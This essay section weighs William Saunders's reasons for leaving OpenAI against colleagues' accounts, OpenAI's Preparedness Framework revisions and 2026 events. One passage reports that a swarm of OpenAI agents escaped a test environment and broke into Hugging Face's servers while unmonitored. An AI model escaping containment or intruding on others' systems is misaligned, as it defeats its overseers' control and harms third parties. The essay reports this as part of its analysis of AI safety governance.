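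In the testimony, Saunders said he left because he had lost faith in OpenAI's decisions. He cited weak security and scarce resources as evidence that the company was not ready for AGI. These problems may have contributed to his resignation, but he did not say they did. He also warned that a new OpenAI model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. That warning has even less to do with his resignation, because OpenAI announced the model seven months after he left.

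Saunders's accounts agree on the central point. In June he said OpenAI had not dealt with his concerns, and in July that it was putting products first. In August he said he could not trust the people making the decisions, and in September that he had lost faith in them. His focus moved from what OpenAI was doing to who had the power to decide, but he never withdrew an earlier reason or gave an unrelated one.

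### What outsiders can check

On the day of the letter, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories did not connect their alarm about their companies to particular products or decisions, and said little about what safe development would look like. The outlet granted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail.

This description was fair at the time. The signatories disclosed little, understandably, since they were asking for the right to disclose, but that left readers with almost nothing to judge them by. The one specific complaint Platformer found in the press coverage came from Kokotajlo, who said some employees suspected Microsoft of adding a newer GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before anyone had tested it properly. Microsoft denied this, but later evidence favored the complaint. In a letter to Altman, two members of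 Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote that Microsoft had reversed course after first denying that it tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. The episode is better evidence about Microsoft than about OpenAI, and Saunders was not the source.

By September he had answered much of the objection. The essay contains a detailed view of what safe development requires, and he had described one internal dispute closely enough for colleagues to recognise it. His more serious claims vary a good deal in how far anyone else can check them:

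| Claim | Support beyond his word | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| The CEO had the main say on releases | Outsiders can compare it with OpenAI's published policy | Little of importance |
| The first draft had no rule on releasing Critical systems | Others took part in the discussion, but he did not name them | The draft itself |
| An executive questioned the need for such a rule | None | The person's name and exact words |
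| Those in power ignored his proposals | None | What he proposed, and to whom |
| Engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Aschenbrenner also called security "egregiously insufficient" | What the weaknesses were, and when they existed |
| OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigorous testing | Other former staff made similar complaints | Examples from his own work |
| The Superalignment team lacked resources | Leike made the same complaint | How much it asked for and received |

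Saunders's claim that the leadership ignored his proposals matters most for understanding his motive, but it is also among the hardest to check. Managers may have considered his ideas and rejected them for good reasons without telling him. That would still explain why he left, but it would be a weaker criticism of OpenAI. His security claim is easier to take seriously because he made it in testimony to Congress, where a knowingly false statement can be a crime, and because OpenAI's engineers could have contradicted him.

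All of these accounts are also retrospective. Saunders has published no memo or resignation letter from before February 2024, and by the time he spoke, the exit agreement had destroyed what trust he had left. He was also campaigning for SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He argued for it in the essay, and about a week earlier Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) accused OpenAI of choosing to "fearmonger and offer excuses" over the bill.

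The essay is also partly circular. His warning signs that it is time to leave include being isolated from power and seeing nobody correct bad decisions. He presumably drew these partly from his time at OpenAI, so OpenAI's matching them adds nothing to the case against it. But he also praised the company for the commitment on dangerous releases and later added points in its favour, which someone inventing a grievance would have had little reason to do.

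### Work after OpenAI

Saunders stayed in research. The research organisation FAR.AI lists a July 2024 paper under the name William Saunders, on ways of measuring how faithfully a "circuit", a small part of a language model, accounts for the model's behaviour. The paper reports that the scores depend partly on researchers' choices about how to measure.

In the essay he wrote that he next planned to help build government or civil society capacity "instead of just joining another lab and hoping for the best". He did so at METR, whose staff page, *William Saunders*, listed him as a member of technical staff in April 2025. The current version lists him as a former member.

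Saunders has since joined Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), which reproduces the list of signatories to a July 2026 public statement of the same name, lists him as an employee there. In August 2024 he had criticised Anthropic for getting California legislators to drop a proposed state body of AI experts from SB 1047, though he thought OpenAI's conduct over the bill was much worse. Joining Anthropic does not break his word, since he had only said what his next job would be. But anything he says about OpenAI now comes from a competitor's employee, which was not true in 2024.

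His public positions from 2025 and 2026 add little about why he resigned. The brief he joined in Musk's lawsuit opposed OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, NBC San Diego reported. The 2026 statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) described these as tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The statement, which OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, requested something close to what Saunders had asked for in the essay, a way out of the race that someone prepares in advance.

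## What colleagues and OpenAI's record add

Almost no public evidence about Saunders's views dates from before he left. The only exception is that his name is not among the 702 signatories on one copy of a November 2023 letter in which OpenAI staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman.

Saunders's absence from that copy may not have been an early protest, because people kept signing the letter after the copy was made. The final letter is usually reported to have had 738 signatures from about 770 staff. On those figures, about 68 people were missing from the copy, and 36 of them, slightly more than half, signed later. Saunders may well have been one of those 36.

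Even a confirmed refusal to sign the letter would be weak evidence about Saunders's motive. Sutskever signed despite having voted to remove Altman, and Business Insider reported that some staff felt pressure to sign. Refusing would be equally consistent with Saunders's later statement that he trusted neither the old board nor the leadership and with a dislike of open letters.

### The Superalignment team and its computing power

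The evidence on resources is better. OpenAI's July 2023 pledge covered only 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If OpenAI's total later quadrupled, the pledge would come to 5% of the new total. OpenAI also expected several teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team had no clear claim to all of the pledged computing power.

Ten months later Sutskever and Leike resigned, and on 17 May 2024 Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He added that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The same day, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

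Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never got close to 20%. The sources also said nobody had settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

This supports Saunders's testimony that the team's leaders struggled to get resources, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. Fulfilling the pledge at an even pace would have required only about 4% of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power by the time the team ended. In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as covering safety work across the whole company, which would be easier to meet because work on making current products safe could count towards it. Outsiders would need OpenAI's own usage figures to determine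 whether it kept the pledge.

Leike's "past few months" may refer partly to the three months after Saunders left, so the shortage could have been milder while Saunders was there.

OpenAI's leaders did not really dispute Leike's complaint. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer statement that he and Altman had both signed. They pointed to the company's work on deploying earlier models safely, said there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI, and accepted that meeting their safety standards might delay releases.

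OpenAI moved the team's members into its other research groups, and John Schulman, a co-founder, took charge of alignment work. On 28 May the board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, so it did little to address worries about the CEO's power. On 16 September, the day before Saunders testified, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, without Altman, and would be able to delay releases. This improved on the arrangement Saunders had objected to.

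Schulman's account is probably the strongest evidence against Saunders's view. He left for Anthropic in August 2024 but wrote that a lack of support for alignment was not the reason, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He had just been running OpenAI's alignment work, and because he was joining a competitor, he had little obvious reason to flatter the company. However, he took over when OpenAI was under heavy criticism for neglecting this research, so his experience may have been better than Leike's.

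### Why colleagues left

Kokotajlo, who refused to sign the exit agreement, gave the reason for leaving closest to Saunders's. He wrote on LessWrong that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Saunders told the Senate almost the same thing five months after Kokotajlo left. By then the two had signed one open letter together and written another, so the similar wording is more a sign of agreement than independent confirmation.

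Leike's complaint was more practical. It concerned priorities, research and computing power, and he did not accuse anyone of bad faith. He told the staff who remained that he believed they could change the company's culture. Saunders had given up on change from inside and wanted outsiders to have a say in the decisions.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, gave notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard about Sutskever's and Leike's resignations. She wrote on X that she had decided independently and shared their concerns. She called for better decision-making, accountability, transparency and policy enforcement, and much of this also appears in Saunders's essay. She was also worried about inequality, rights and the environment, which feature little in his account.

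Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is harder to use as evidence because OpenAI fired him. In a June 2024 podcast interview, he said that he had written a memo about poor security and shared it with board members after a serious incident. He said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. He also said the leak it accused him of was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal and disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

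Aschenbrenner supports Saunders on security, and perhaps on what happened to people who objected. But they disagree sharply about the race to AGI. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build AGI before China and to secure American labs to stay ahead, while Saunders feared a race in which both sides cut corners.

The agreement among these people is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Saunders, Leike and Aschenbrenner all worked on Superalignment, where they would have heard the same complaints and discussed them with one another. Krueger's agreement is stronger evidence than another team member's would be, because she worked elsewhere and decided to leave before the news broke.

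People who stayed have also said little publicly, and their silence isn't evidence for or against Saunders's account. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Some of those 16 may have thought that Saunders was wrong, or that the problems were ordinary and fixable. Others may have agreed with him but kept quiet to protect their jobs, which is presumably also why four employees still at OpenAI signed the June letter anonymously.

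### The release limit since 2023

The release limit that Saunders credited appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI replaced that version with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which changed the test for release but hardly changed who applies it.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risk is "medium" or lower with safeguards in place | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
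| Further development | Only if the risk is "high" or lower with safeguards in place | Halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Final decision | The CEO, or someone the CEO names | The same |
| Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders appoint members, consulting the board | Company leaders appoint members |
| Board | May reverse a decision | May reverse a decision |

Under the first version, OpenAI would test a model again with its safeguards on to see whether the rating had fallen. The second version dropped that method, which OpenAI called flawed, along with the low and medium ratings. The Safety Advisory Group now weighs evidence about each safeguard and makes a recommendation.

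There is a good case for the change, since a model can be dangerously capable and still hard to misuse. But "sufficiently" leaves more to judgement than a rating of "medium" did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon afterwards, praised the clearer structure but concluded that the new version "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that safeguards would work.

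OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI would still be reasoning like a company in a race, and Saunders had wanted it to treat such reasoning with suspicion.

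His complaint about the CEO still holds on paper. Both versions let the CEO decide without the advisory group, and the 2025 version adds that the CEO's role includes "accepting any residual risks". The board has had the power to reverse a decision from the start. Saunders's essay plays down that power, though after the board crisis he had reason to doubt that directors would use it.

The first real test of the rule for Critical systems came in 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found that a different model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity.

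OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models the company meant to release next. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and promised to revise the framework. Saunders had asked for a willingness to delay as one of his "lifeboats", so these delays count in OpenAI's favour, even though it took a break-in to prompt them.

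On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI added monitoring and restricted the most advanced cyber features to selected testers. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

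The limit Saunders won would also have allowed OpenAI to release a Critical system if safeguards had brought its risk rating down to medium, even though such a release sounds like what he had argued against in 2023. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra would have met that limit, because the company no longer produces that rating. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse don't settle the question either, since other safeguards might have caught them.

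In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical, but it seems not to have released a new version before Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its training safeguards on 28 September.

It is also unclear who does the assessing. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

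Saunders correctly predicted that OpenAI would keep the final judgement for itself when a dangerous system arrived. Nothing OpenAI did with Astra helps establish whether executives ignored his proposals in 2023.

### Dissent in 2026

Saunders had feared that OpenAI could fire and then silence a dissenting safety adviser. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

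Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. Both believed they had stayed within their jobs, and Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox and reported it within minutes. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to that inbox.

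Both sides seem to agree that contact with outsiders was at issue for Korbak and Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he had communicated with METR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), quotes Balesni as saying he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The two sides disagree about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was making them up as the investigation went along. Neither side has published the policies or the messages, which would probably settle this.

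OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. A company has good reason to protect information about a break-in investigation, and researchers can misjudge what they may share. But even justified dismissals could frighten other staff, particularly those whose work depends on talking to outside evaluators. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such organisations, which seems reasonable whoever is right about the firings.

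The second half of Saunders's fear did not come true for them. They criticised OpenAI publicly within about a week, which the 2024 exit agreement would have forbidden if they had signed it.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at around the same time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his Atlantic essay, in which he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that failures do more damage as the technology improves. Saunders had made a similar point by comparison with the Titanic. Robinson also wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices", and his argument holds even if everyone at OpenAI means well, which Saunders had stopped believing about the leadership.

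The 2026 dismissals don't show how OpenAI treated dissent in 2024. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until they were fired, staff could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. If so, OpenAI was by then more tolerant of dissent than Saunders's account suggests. But none of the three appears to have worked there in early 2024, so they cannot say what it was like when he resigned. Aschenbrenner's firing, eight weeks after Saunders left, is much more relevant to that period, though OpenAI disputes his version too.
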